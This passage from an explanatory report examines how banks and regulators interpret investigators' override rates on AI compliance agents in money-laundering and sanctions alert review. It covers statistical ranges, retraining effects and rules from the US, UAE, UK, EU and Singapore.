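None of the executives QA Financial quotes mentions an override rate. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes case studies involving a central store of models, monitoring and a coding assistant. In the same month, the Association of Banks in Singapore issued its *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia describes the handbook's case studies as document extraction and code generation. These tasks are poor guides to alert review because a programmer who rejects a suggested line of code can usually find out within minutes whether the alternative works, but an investigator may never learn whether closing an alert was right.

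The June consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes financial institutions that track overrides, analyse the patterns, and use them to improve both the AI and human oversight of it. They investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, as well as overrides that suggest "pervasive misalignment". They set performance thresholds, preferably before seeing the results, and review them periodically. These are recommended practices, though worded as descriptions of what institutions do, so the report is weak evidence of how many banks follow them. Its sections on performance and human oversight contain no numerical limits for overrides. The final version came out in October, and its 12 practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial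 Services* (2026).

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry group, argued in its July response to the consultation that sound practices and case studies should not become prescriptive.

OCBC in Singapore uses one agent to look for errors and unreliable sources in other agents' work on private-bank onboarding, according to The Asian Banker's *How is OCBC using agentic AI to cut private banking onboarding times*. The Straits Times' *Human review remains critical in processes* (2025) reports that a central system also monitors the accuracy and consistency of all the bank's generative and agentic models. Both checks could help a bank estimate its agents' error rates, but neither measures whether staff catch the errors that remain.

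Vendors are more willing to publish figures. In a trial of sanctions agents from the software company SymphonyAI, agents and investigators agreed on more than 98% of decisions, according to RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%*. If the investigators decided separately, this is good evidence that the agents were about as accurate as the investigators. If the investigators were approving the agents' decisions, it is an override rate below 2%, which could mean that the agents were accurate or that the investigators approved decisions without checking them properly.

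### The 2–5% and 20–30% limits

One rule of thumb in advice on complying with the EU's AI Act is that an override rate below 2–5% may indicate automation bias and a rate above 20–30% may indicate a weak system. The advice gives no study or calculation to support these figures. It also recommends basing the range on the system's documented accuracy, which would often give a different range. The limits are also vague, since a rate of 3% is a warning if the lower limit is 5% but normal if it is 2%.

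Under the override-rate formula, investigators who catch 80% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct recommendations will reach the 5% lower limit only if the agent is wrong about 5% of the time. They will reach the 20% upper limit only if it is wrong about 24% of the time. A competent team with a good agent would therefore fall below the lower limit, while the same team could stay below the upper limit with an agent that got nearly a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

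For some alerts, even perfect investigators would have an override rate far below 2%. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models that a bank can run on its own computers, using public sanctions lists and invented customers. The models cleared about 2% of the listed people whom a simple rule had escalated. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 sanctions alerts concerned people who really were on a list, a similar agent would wrongly clear two of them. Investigators who caught both and made no mistakes would have an upward override rate of about 0.02%. The paper concludes that the alerts a model clears are the ones people need to review, and the override rate would be lowest for those alerts.

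For other alerts, investigators who made no mistakes would override most recommendations to escalate. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, only 31% of the money-laundering alerts that a language model escalated deserved it when the model couldn't retrieve further evidence, so these investigators would reverse the other 69%. The paper's best method did better, but its F1 score was only 0.62. F1 combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of deserving alerts that the method escalated, so at least one of those shares was 62% or lower.

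A high rate can also come from a narrow disagreement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that investigates alerts for analysts in a cybersecurity team and drafts their reports. The analysts kept its recommended action in 69% of drafts, so the override rate was 31%, above even the looser upper limit. But they largely kept its evidence and analysis, and cut only the closing sentences that recommended an action. They cut these for 24 of the 40 findings the companion had marked uncertain and 10 of the 30 it had marked malicious, and they never added a stronger action. Often they knew from experience how common a harmless oddity was, which the companion had no tool to check.

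### Setting a range from measured performance

A bank can calculate its own range if it has measured the agent's error rate, e, and decided how well investigators should perform. Suppose blind reviewers find that the agent is wrong 4% of the time, and the bank wants investigators to catch at least 80% of errors (d) and override no more than 1% of correct recommendations (f).

Investigators who just meet the 80% standard and never override a correct recommendation will have an override rate of 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. If they also override 1% of correct recommendations, the rate rises by 0.96 × 0.01, to about 4.2%. A team that catches every error could reach 5.0% without breaking either standard, so the upper limit should be 5.0% to avoid investigating the best teams.

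| Override rate | What it implies when e is 4% |
|---|---|
| Below 3.2% | Investigators catch fewer than 80% of errors |
| 3.2% to 4.2% | They may or may not meet the standard |
| 4.2% to 5.0% | They catch at least 80% of errors, provided f is no more than 1% |
| Above 5.0% | They override more than 1% of correct recommendations |

An observed override rate of 1.5% means investigators catch at most 37.5% of errors (1.5 ÷ 4). A rate of 3.2% looks acceptable, but the detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 80%, depending on how many overrides are mistaken. The bank needs seeded cases to narrow that range.

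The limits are only as accurate as the estimate of the error rate e. If the 4% came from 32 errors in a sample of 800, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2.8%, which would put the lower limit at about 2.2%. An observed override rate of 2.5% is therefore a reason to test more before blaming the investigators, but 1.5% is too low under either estimate.

Test data can also be faulty. In the sanctions study, a safety test that the author had specified in advance passed only because of an error in the data. Running a simple rule through the same test revealed the error. A bank can do the same check with little effort by running a simple rule on the alerts it uses to measure its agent.

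With the same standards for investigators, different alert types have very different ranges. The error rates here are invented.

| Alert type | Agent error rate | Acceptable override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions name matches | 0.5% | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| Structuring | 4% | 3.2% to 5.0% |
| Complex transaction patterns | 15% | 12% to 15.9% |

None of these ranges overlap. A single range covering all three would run from 0.4% to 15.9%. A structuring team whose rate had dropped to 0.5% would fall within it and raise no concern, even though the team would be missing at least seven errors in eight. The bank should also calculate separate ranges for upward and downward overrides, and might reasonably require a higher detection rate for wrong closures than for needless escalations.

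Each range applies to one version of the agent. If an update halves the error rate on structuring alerts to 2%, the range becomes 1.6% to 3.0%, and a team whose override rate stays in the old range is probably rejecting too many good recommendations.

### When the caseload changes

A bank's total override rate can change substantially when the mix of alerts changes, even if investigators work the same way as before. Suppose a team overrides 1% of recommendations on sanctions alerts and 8% on transaction alerts. With 5,000 of each, it makes 50 + 400 = 450 overrides, a rate of 4.5%. If the next month brings 8,000 sanctions alerts and 2,000 transaction alerts, it makes 80 + 160 = 240 overrides, and the rate falls to 2.4%. A manager who sees only the total rate could conclude that the investigators had stopped paying attention.

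A change in the caseload can also hide a real decline, which is more dangerous. If the mix moves to 2,000 sanctions alerts and 8,000 transaction alerts while the override rate on transaction alerts drops from 8% to 5.4%, the overall override rate stays at about 4.5%.

Besides showing each alert type separately, a bank can recalculate the overall override rate as if the mix of alert types had not changed, much as health statisticians adjust death rates for age. With a fixed half-and-half mix, the adjusted rate stays at 4.5% in the first case and falls to 3.2% in the second. This adjustment works only if the alerts within each type stay similar. If the bank starts letting the agent close the easiest transaction alerts without human sign-off, the override rate on the remaining ones will probably rise, and reweighting by alert type will not correct for that.

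### When overrides retrain the agent

Many systems use investigators' decisions to improve the agent. Sardine has compliance officers confirm every decision its agent makes, and calculates the agent's accuracy by comparing its outputs with "ground truth". If accuracy starts to deviate, engineers receive an alert to begin training the next version. LatticeFlow's summary of the controls in a Singapore government framework for AI agents also includes feeding overrides back into the agent.

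Retraining an agent on overrides should make them rarer, whether the agent learns from the investigators' corrections or copies their mistakes. In this example, teams at two banks each review 10,000 recommendations, 400 of which are wrong. Each bank then retrains its agent on all the sign-offs. For simplicity, each new agent copies its bank's investigators perfectly, and the next month brings the same kinds of alerts.

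| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 320 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 96 of 9,600 | 288 of 9,600 |
| Override rate before retraining | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Wrong recommendations after retraining | 176 | 568 |
| Override rate after retraining | 0% | 0% |

After retraining, the careful team's agent still makes the 80 errors that investigators missed and has learned 96 new ones from their mistaken overrides, but it is much better than before. The careless team's agent is worse. The two teams' override rates are almost the same before retraining and identical afterwards. If either bank measured accuracy by how often investigators agreed with the agent, it would report 100%.

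Real agents don't copy people this faithfully, and people aren't this consistent, so overrides would not vanish. The remaining errors would still tend to be ones investigators don't notice. An 80% detection rate measured before retraining may therefore be far too high afterwards, so the bank has to remeasure both d and e.

Sardine's own findings are a reason to be careful about what to treat as the correct answer. Sardine reports that people frequently depart from written policy, and that agents in some cases reached 100% precision when human reviewers were below 95%. That comparison must have used a standard other than the reviewers' own decisions, because otherwise the reviewers would have scored 100% by definition.

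A safer method is to retrain only on overrides that a blind reviewer has confirmed. In the careful team's case, the agent would then learn the 320 good corrections and none of the 96 bad ones, leaving 80 errors. The bank should also keep a set of alerts with independently agreed dispositions, never use them for training, and test every new version of the agent on them. If the override rate falls and the new version makes fewer errors on this set, the agent has probably improved. If only the override rate falls, the agent may have learned the investigators' habits, or the investigators may have stopped checking.

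### What should follow a breach

When the override rate leaves its range, the bank should first rule out a change in how overrides are counted, the caseload or the agent version, which takes a few hours with a good log. If the rate is still too low, the bank should send a fresh sample of accepted recommendations for blind review and add some seeded cases. If it is too high, sorting the overrides by alert type, direction and reason code will often reveal a single cause, as it did with the beach cafés.

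The FSB matches the response to how bad the results are. Mildly concerning results may need only further testing and closer monitoring. Poor results can mean updating, rebuilding or retiring the AI. In the meantime, a bank can add more intensive human oversight or restrict the agent to lower-risk work. More oversight is a weak remedy when oversight has failed, so a bank whose investigators miss most errors would do better to restrict the agent, cut caseloads or have a second person review closures before they take effect.

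The bank also has to review the alerts that investigators have already signed off. If 4% of the agent's recommendations are wrong and investigators override only 1.5%, they accept at least 250 wrong recommendations in every 10,000. At 10,000 recommendations a month, three months of the low rate would leave at least 750 to find. The bank should look for wrongly closed alerts first, because nobody else will look at those customers. Telling investigators to override more would bring the rate back into range, but it wouldn't reopen any of these cases.

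Banks benefit from deciding beforehand who investigates a breach. The FSB recommends that the staff who monitor an AI system after launch not be the ones who designed or developed it. People who promised savings from the agent have an interest in reading a low override rate as proof that it works.

The FSB suggests that institutions define triggers, based on performance metrics or user requests, for switching between forms of human oversight. If a bank lets the agent close alerts alone once the override rate is low, a team that approves everything unread will meet that condition sooner than a careful team. The trigger should instead be the agent's error rate in blind review, especially for closures.

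### What a useful management report shows

In the month this example covers, the team reviewed 8,000 sanctions alerts and 2,000 transaction alerts. The transaction alerts all involve complex patterns, so the ranges come from the earlier table.

| | Sanctions alerts | Transaction alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Alerts the agent closed without sign-off | 12,000 | 0 |
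| Overrides (upward / downward) | 80 (8 / 72) | 160 (30 / 130) |
| Override rate | 1% | 8% |
| Agent errors found in blind review | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Acceptable override rate | 0.4% to 1.5% | 12% to 15.9% |
| Seeded errors caught | 88 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Estimated wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 156 |

A report that gave only the total override rate would show 2.4%. If it split that rate by alert type but left out the error rates, investigators would seem much more sceptical when reviewing transaction alerts, where they override eight times as often. But they also accept about 30 times as many wrong recommendations on those alerts, which make up only a fifth of the caseload. Their override rate there is low enough that they can catch at most 53% of the errors, and the results from the seeded cases are consistent with that limit.

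The estimate of five missed errors in the sanctions column could be several times too low or too high, because four errors in 800 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.3%. The report should print that uncertainty beside the estimate. The 12,000 sanctions alerts that the agent closed without sign-off also need a separate blind review to estimate their error rate.

The report should also include returns, rewritten narratives, and a chart of the past year that marks the date of each agent update. Senior managers need to know who will reopen the transaction closures and by what date, but they don't need individual investigators' rates.

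## How examiners and other authorities read the figures

How an examiner reads a bank's override rate depends on which authority they work for. Bank supervisors first dealt with overrides in credit scoring and have mostly worried about high rates, which suggest that staff are ignoring a model or that the model is poor. Data-protection authorities have mostly worried about staff routinely agreeing with the machine, because the bank may then be attributing automated decisions to a person.

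Neither approach originated in alert review. A lender that ignores its scores may lose money or discriminate, and a person turned down by software may have nobody to appeal to. In alert review, the most serious mistake is wrongly closing an alert, which costs the bank nothing at the time and gives the customer no reason to complain.

### Lending and the unwritten 10% guideline

In a 1997 bulletin, the OCC listed problems that its examiners had found in banks' use of credit-scoring models. One was inconsistent use, "including excessive overrides". The OCC expected managers to review how overridden loans performed, but the bulletin's main text gives no number for "excessive".

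Bankers came to believe that examiners had a numerical threshold for overrides. A reader asked a compliance newsletter whether examiners would look for discrimination if a lender overrode more than 10% of its scores. Compliance Action (1999) replied that this was the "word on the street", at least about OCC examiners, but that it was not in their written procedures and could change at any time. The newsletter advised lenders to audit their overrides once the rate reached 5%, or sooner, and to look for patterns by branch and loan officer.

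The 10% guideline is hearsay, and it concerned discrimination rather than the quality of review. Even as a test for discrimination, it was crude. Suppose loan officers approve 40 of 500 low-scoring applicants from one ethnic group and 5 of 500 from another. The low-side override rate is 4.5%, below the guideline, but applicants in the first group are eight times as likely to get an exception. An examiner who suspects that investigators close alerts more readily for customers with familiar names would also need to split the overrides by group.

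Compliance Action also suggested looking at bad loans. It argued that if a disproportionate number of them are loans the score would have declined, the lender has concrete evidence that the scoring system works and the loan officer's judgment doesn't. Such a result would support only the claim that the score ranks people sensibly. Low scorers default more often on average, but the officers may still have picked the best of them. To find out whether they did, the lender would have to know how the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

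The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller US banks, gave its examiners more detailed instructions in its 2007 credit card manual. The manual's chapter *Scoring and Modeling* compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score. It accepts that business reasons can justify a temporary rise, for example while staff gain confidence in a new system. Examiners are to review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the override reports and track how the overridden accounts perform, and determine whether overrides have hurt the quality of the bank's loans.

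None of those steps involves checking whether there are too few overrides. This makes sense in lending, where a bank can let the score decide and is following its own policy if nobody overrides it. But a bank that requires sign-off on alerts is claiming that a person reviewed each one, so a lack of overrides raises a question about that claim.

### What the 2011 guidance added

In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered models of every kind and became the main US reference on overrides. In it, the agencies treated each override as a sign that the model was not performing as intended or had limitations, and they told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed.

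Under this guidance, a model often needs revision if the override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve on the model's results. The second condition can apply even when the rate is low. At Bank C, in the earlier example, investigators overrode 2.29% of recommendations, correcting 180 wrong ones and spoiling 49 correct ones. Because these overrides improved the results overall, a reader following the guidance would conclude that the agent needed work, but only after checking whether the overrides were correct.

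The passage on overrides has no matching warning about low rates, but other parts of the guidance contain related ones. They say that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, and may wrongly conclude that a model is safe because its results look favourable. A recommendation to close is such a result for an investigator with a long queue. The guidance also tells banks to be cautious when a model matches a benchmark, because the match may give them false comfort.

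### A stricter rule in the United Arab Emirates

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) goes further than US regulators did. Its *Input and Output Overrides* requires a bank to limit how often and how far its staff override models. If staff override a model "frequently and materially", the bank must not consider it fit for purpose and must recalibrate or replace it. The rule covers all model types but gives no number for "frequently", so each bank must set its own limit.

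The rule also counts changes to a model's inputs as overrides, so Polish caseworkers who chose answers to get a particular profile would have been overriding the system. Their ministry left these cases out of its figure of under 4%.

Staff must document and justify every override and get approval at the appropriate level, and the risk management function must review overrides by business lines before they take effect. These rules are sensible for a credit model that staff adjust a few times a year. If a bank applied them to investigators who make hundreds of overrides a month, disagreeing would take much more effort. In the threshold model from earlier, with half of wrong acceptances discovered, increasing the effort of an override from 2 to 6 would raise the threshold for overriding from 40% to 53%. An investigator who thought the agent was as likely to be wrong as right would then accept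 its recommendation.

An agent that investigators often override may also be worth keeping. In the earlier table of ranges, good investigators override between 12% and 15.9% of recommendations on complex transaction patterns. A bank could reasonably keep an agent that gathers the evidence well and is wrong 15% of the time, if investigators catch most of its mistakes.

### What US regulators withdrew in April

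On 17 April 2026 the three US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 credit-scoring bulletin, which was the main US text on overrides, and a 2021 statement on applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems, which was the US text written for this kind of compliance work. It also withdrew its handbook on model risk.

The replacement, which appears in full in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not discuss overrides. It comes closest when it notes that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and when it advises seeking feedback from a model's users. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. That definition fits the people who test an agent better than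 it fits an investigator working through a queue.

It also excludes simple rule-based software, as well as generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these kinds of AI are novel and changing quickly. In the restaurant case, it would cover a statistical model that scored the same deposits for risk, but not the structuring rule that raised the alert or the agent that recommended closing it.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if a poorly managed model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A footnote leaves the choice of controls for tools outside the guidance's scope to the bank's own risk management. A US bank can therefore set its own limits on override rates, but it remains responsible for the suspicious activity it fails to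 report.

The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In mid-June Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described this request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since.

### What US examiners ask now

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending, customer checks and sanctions screening. Examiners were also asking about human oversight, vendors, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that can stop a system. The sources said regulators wanted to understand what banks were doing and were not yet telling them what to do. None of the questions they described was specifically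 about override rates, though a bank asked to show that its human oversight works might well cite its override rate.

State regulators' umbrella group also published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. It has 16 components, including human review, performance monitoring and testing. The OCC wants more intensive controls where an agent's failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. By that standard, an agent that closes sanctions alerts on its own deserves closer attention than a more sophisticated agent that only drafts narratives.

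Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes two forms of human control in the framework. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it. With a human "on the loop", a person actively monitors the system and can intervene in practice. An investigator who signs off each alert is in the loop. A colleague who samples automatic closures a week later fits neither description well, because the closures have already taken effect.

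The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, such as a wrongly closed alert on a major launderer, which would barely change an average. It also covers evidence that controls continue to work, which is a more useful way to look at sign-off than the 2011 guidance offered. That guidance used overrides to judge the model, whereas an examiner who treats sign-off as a control can ask the bank to show that sign-off stops mistakes.

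The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC says it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) points out that banks usually comply closely with such guidance. The OCC also discloses that it used AI to prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Banks say much the same about their alerts, but neither statement shows how closely anyone read the text.

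### When routine agreement is the warning

UK data-protection law gives people extra rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has legal effects or affects someone to a similar degree. These rights don't apply if human sign-off at a bank is meaningful, so the bank has a legal interest in showing that it is.

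In a 2019 blog post, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to a summary by Data Protection Report. The law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

Under the ICO's test, a reviewer who accepts 99.5% of recommendations has not failed if the bank can show that they examined the cases, and a higher override rate is not enough to pass. The ICO also wanted reviewers to have information that the system does not consider, such as an interview with a job applicant, and a sense of how often the system could be wrong. They should be confident that overriding it won't count against them. An investigator who sees only the agent's summary would have trouble considering anything the agent left out, and one who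 has to defend every override to QA may not feel free to disagree with the agent.

The ICO's audit toolkit *Human review* lists ways to meet the regulator's expectations, including logging each override with its reasons, giving reviewers a manageable caseload, and making sure they are independent enough to influence senior decisions. The organisation should also document its sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable error rate, but the ICO does not set values for the last two.

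The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The description is brief and rather unclear, but a seeded case would serve the purpose. The ICO lists the override log as a way to meet its expectations and mystery shopping only as an option, which is odd because the log alone can't show what reviewers missed.

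The toolkit also warns that reviewers can introduce errors, including mistaken overrides, that affect the AI system's later decisions, as happens when a bank retrains its agent on bad sign-offs. It recommends having a way to re-review decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

### Reviewing a decision after a complaint

The ICO updated its draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, after changes in UK law, and consulted on it until 29 May. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request after a significant, solely automated decision. Neither can be a token gesture, and a reviewer needs training to understand the system's limitations, access to the relevant facts, and authority to change the outcome.

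Checking a sample of automatic decisions doesn't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. A bank that lets its agent freeze accounts and checks one freeze in twenty would still have to offer a review to any customer entitled to one. It would normally have a month to respond to a customer's request.

The ICO adds that a system may have problems if reviewers regularly change its decisions when people challenge them. Like bank supervisors, the data-protection regulator treats a high rate here as a warning sign. But the reversal rate for challenged decisions is not comparable with an override rate, because people are more likely to challenge decisions they think are wrong. Suppose an agent freezes 1,000 accounts, 50 customers object, and reviewers release 15 of those accounts. They have reversed 30% of the challenged decisions but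 only 1.5% of all freezes. The share of wrong freezes could be much higher than 1.5%, because some customers will not know how to object.

According to Inside Privacy's summary of the draft, the ICO does not count careful system design as human involvement, because the designer's work ends before the system decides anything about a real person. The summary also covers the ICO's review of recruitment, in which more than 30 employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. Banks describe their compliance agents in much the same way, so they should expect a regulator to check the description against what investigators do.

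### Decisions that data-protection law leaves out

Closing an alert usually has no adverse effect on the customer, so these rules rarely apply to it. They matter more when a bank freezes an account, rejects an applicant or ends a relationship. The ICO uses an automated account freeze as an example of a decision that may be significant for some people and not for others. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everybody unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart.

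The rules also protect individuals rather than companies. Freezing the account of the restaurant in the earlier example may not be a decision about a person if the restaurant is a limited company, but it could be if the owner trades under their own name.

A data-protection regulator is most interested in whether investigators reject recommendations that would harm an innocent customer, while a money-laundering examiner cares more about whether they reject closures that would let a guilty one carry on. A combined override rate doesn't serve either of them well because it mixes the two kinds of rejection.

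### What courts have said about token review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions in similar terms. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which calculated scores for lenders but did not decide on loans itself. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time.

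The ruling concerns scores that lenders rely on, and it sets no numerical threshold. But it means that very frequent agreement with a score can have legal consequences, including for the company that supplied it. A vendor could face the same argument if its agent recommends refusing an applicant and its client banks almost always comply with such recommendations.

In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered whether human review at Uber was substantive. Uber had deactivated drivers after its software flagged possible fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. It based that judgment on what Uber could show about the review, not on how often staff had disagreed with the software.

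### The EU's money-laundering rules and the AI Act

From 10 July 2027, banks in the EU will also have to follow a rule specific to this work. Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation allows them to make decisions with automated processes, including AI, on certain conditions. One condition is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to start, refuse or maintain a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change how thoroughly the bank checks a customer. The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate.

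Article 76 covers decisions in the customer's favour as well as against them. At Sardine's client, compliance officers agreed with every approval that the agent recommended for new customers. UK data-protection law would require little for those approvals, but Article 76 would require meaningful human intervention in each of them. Since the stated purpose of that intervention is accuracy, the best evidence would be that officers stop bad approvals when the agent recommends them, and an override rate of zero is no evidence that they do.

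The regulation does not define "meaningful". Its list covers a review that decides whether to keep a customer but does not mention closing an alert, so a routine closure may fall outside it. Customers can also ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity, because an explanation would reveal the report to the suspect.

The EU's AI Act probably does not cover most of these agents. Its human oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems, whose overseers must be able to override them and remain aware of automation bias. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It does not mention money-laundering alerts or sanctions screening at banks, and it excludes biometric checks that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as comparing a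 selfie with a passport. An agent that also judged whether an applicant should get credit could still be high-risk. The 2–5% and 20–30% limits discussed earlier come from advice on complying with this Act, so for most alert review they have neither a legal nor a statistical basis.

### Advice from Brussels and Singapore

The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in a 2025 paper on human oversight that people may be afraid to override a system, which could explain a low override rate. If fear is the cause, training investigators to spot errors will achieve little, because they may already have spotted them. The paper does not bind banks, because the Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

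In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, which proposed that financial institutions assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS can consider a bank's compliance with them when it assesses the bank. Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for AI agents, which covers all industries, recommends human approval at important points. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to audit whether their human oversight is still effective, an audit that an override rate alone can't replace.

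The table compares the main rules and guidance.

| Rule or guidance | Does it bind banks? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Statistical models, but not generative or agentic AI |
| US framework for OCC examiners, November 2026 | No, but examiners may use it | AI in ordinary banking business |
| UAE rule on overrides | Yes, for institutions under the central bank's supervision | Changes to the inputs and outputs of models |
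| UK data-protection law and the GDPR | Yes | Significant decisions about individuals without meaningful human involvement |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | Yes, from July 2027 | Customer relationships, occasional transactions and the level of customer checks |
| EU AI Act's rules on human oversight | Yes, for high-risk systems | Probably not most alert review |
| UK audit toolkit, EU paper on oversight and Singapore's guidance | No | Human oversight of AI more generally |

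### No official threshold and no known case

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have set a numerical threshold for a compliance agent's override rate. The 10% guideline was never in the examination procedures, and the UAE rule and the UK toolkit leave the numbers to each organisation. According to Morrison Foerster, metrics and thresholds under the OCC's new framework may vary with a use's consequences, its autonomy and how quickly it changes. That would make a single threshold for all agents hard to justify.

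No public enforcement case appears to rest on an override rate either. This is not very surprising, since most of these agents are new and examiners' findings are usually confidential. Money-laundering cases also tend to concern what a bank missed. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, its main failing was leaving trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored. If an agent wrongly closes thousands of alerts, prosecutors are likely to start with the customers behind those alerts, and a healthy override rate would be a weak defence.

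A low override rate could still harm a bank in such a case. If a blind review had told managers that the agent was wrong 4% of the time, and investigators were overriding 1%, the bank's own records would show that at least three-quarters of the errors were getting through. Managers would find it hard to argue afterwards that they couldn't have known.

### One rate of 1%, read three ways

Suppose a bank reports that investigators overrode 100 of its agent's 10,000 recommendations last month. An examiner trained on the old lending rules would see a rate far below 10% and might conclude that the agent works well. A data-protection regulator would see that investigators agreed with the agent 99% of the time and ask whether they were reading the files. A money-laundering examiner couldn't conclude much without knowing which recommendations the investigators had rejected.

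The counts behind the 1% give each of them something different to worry about.

| Agent's recommendation | Recommendations reviewed | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Escalate the alert | 700 | 80 | 11.4% |
| Restrict the customer's account | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **100** | **1%** |

The model examiner now finds a high override rate among the escalations. They would ask for the reason codes on those 80 overrides, the agent's recent updates, and a second opinion on whether the investigators were right. If blind reviewers confirm 75 of the 80, and all 75 result from the same faulty instruction, the bank should correct the agent, as it did with the beach cafés.

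The data-protection regulator would look at the 300 account restrictions, at least where the customers are individuals. With no overrides in 300 reviews, the long-run override rate could be as high as 1%, so the zero alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The regulator could ask which records investigators opened, how long they had, what training they received and whether they could release an account without a manager's permission. Results from seeded cases would be even better evidence. If a blind review found that 12 of the 300 restrictions were wrong, the investigators would have missed all 12. The bank would then struggle to call their involvement meaningful, and it might have to offer all the affected customers an explanation and a fresh review.

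The money-laundering examiner would be most concerned about the closures. If blind review put the agent's error rate on closures at 1%, about 90 would have been wrong, and investigators could have caught at most 20 of them. The examiner would want the bank to find the other 70 or more, and to test investigators with seeded closures before letting the agent close any alerts alone.

The bank can't satisfy all three by aiming for a different total override rate. If it corrects the faulty instruction, the 75 justified overrides of escalations disappear, and the total rate falls from 1% to about 0.25%. The agent has improved and investigators work as before, but anyone who judges sign-off by the total rate would think sign-off had got worse.
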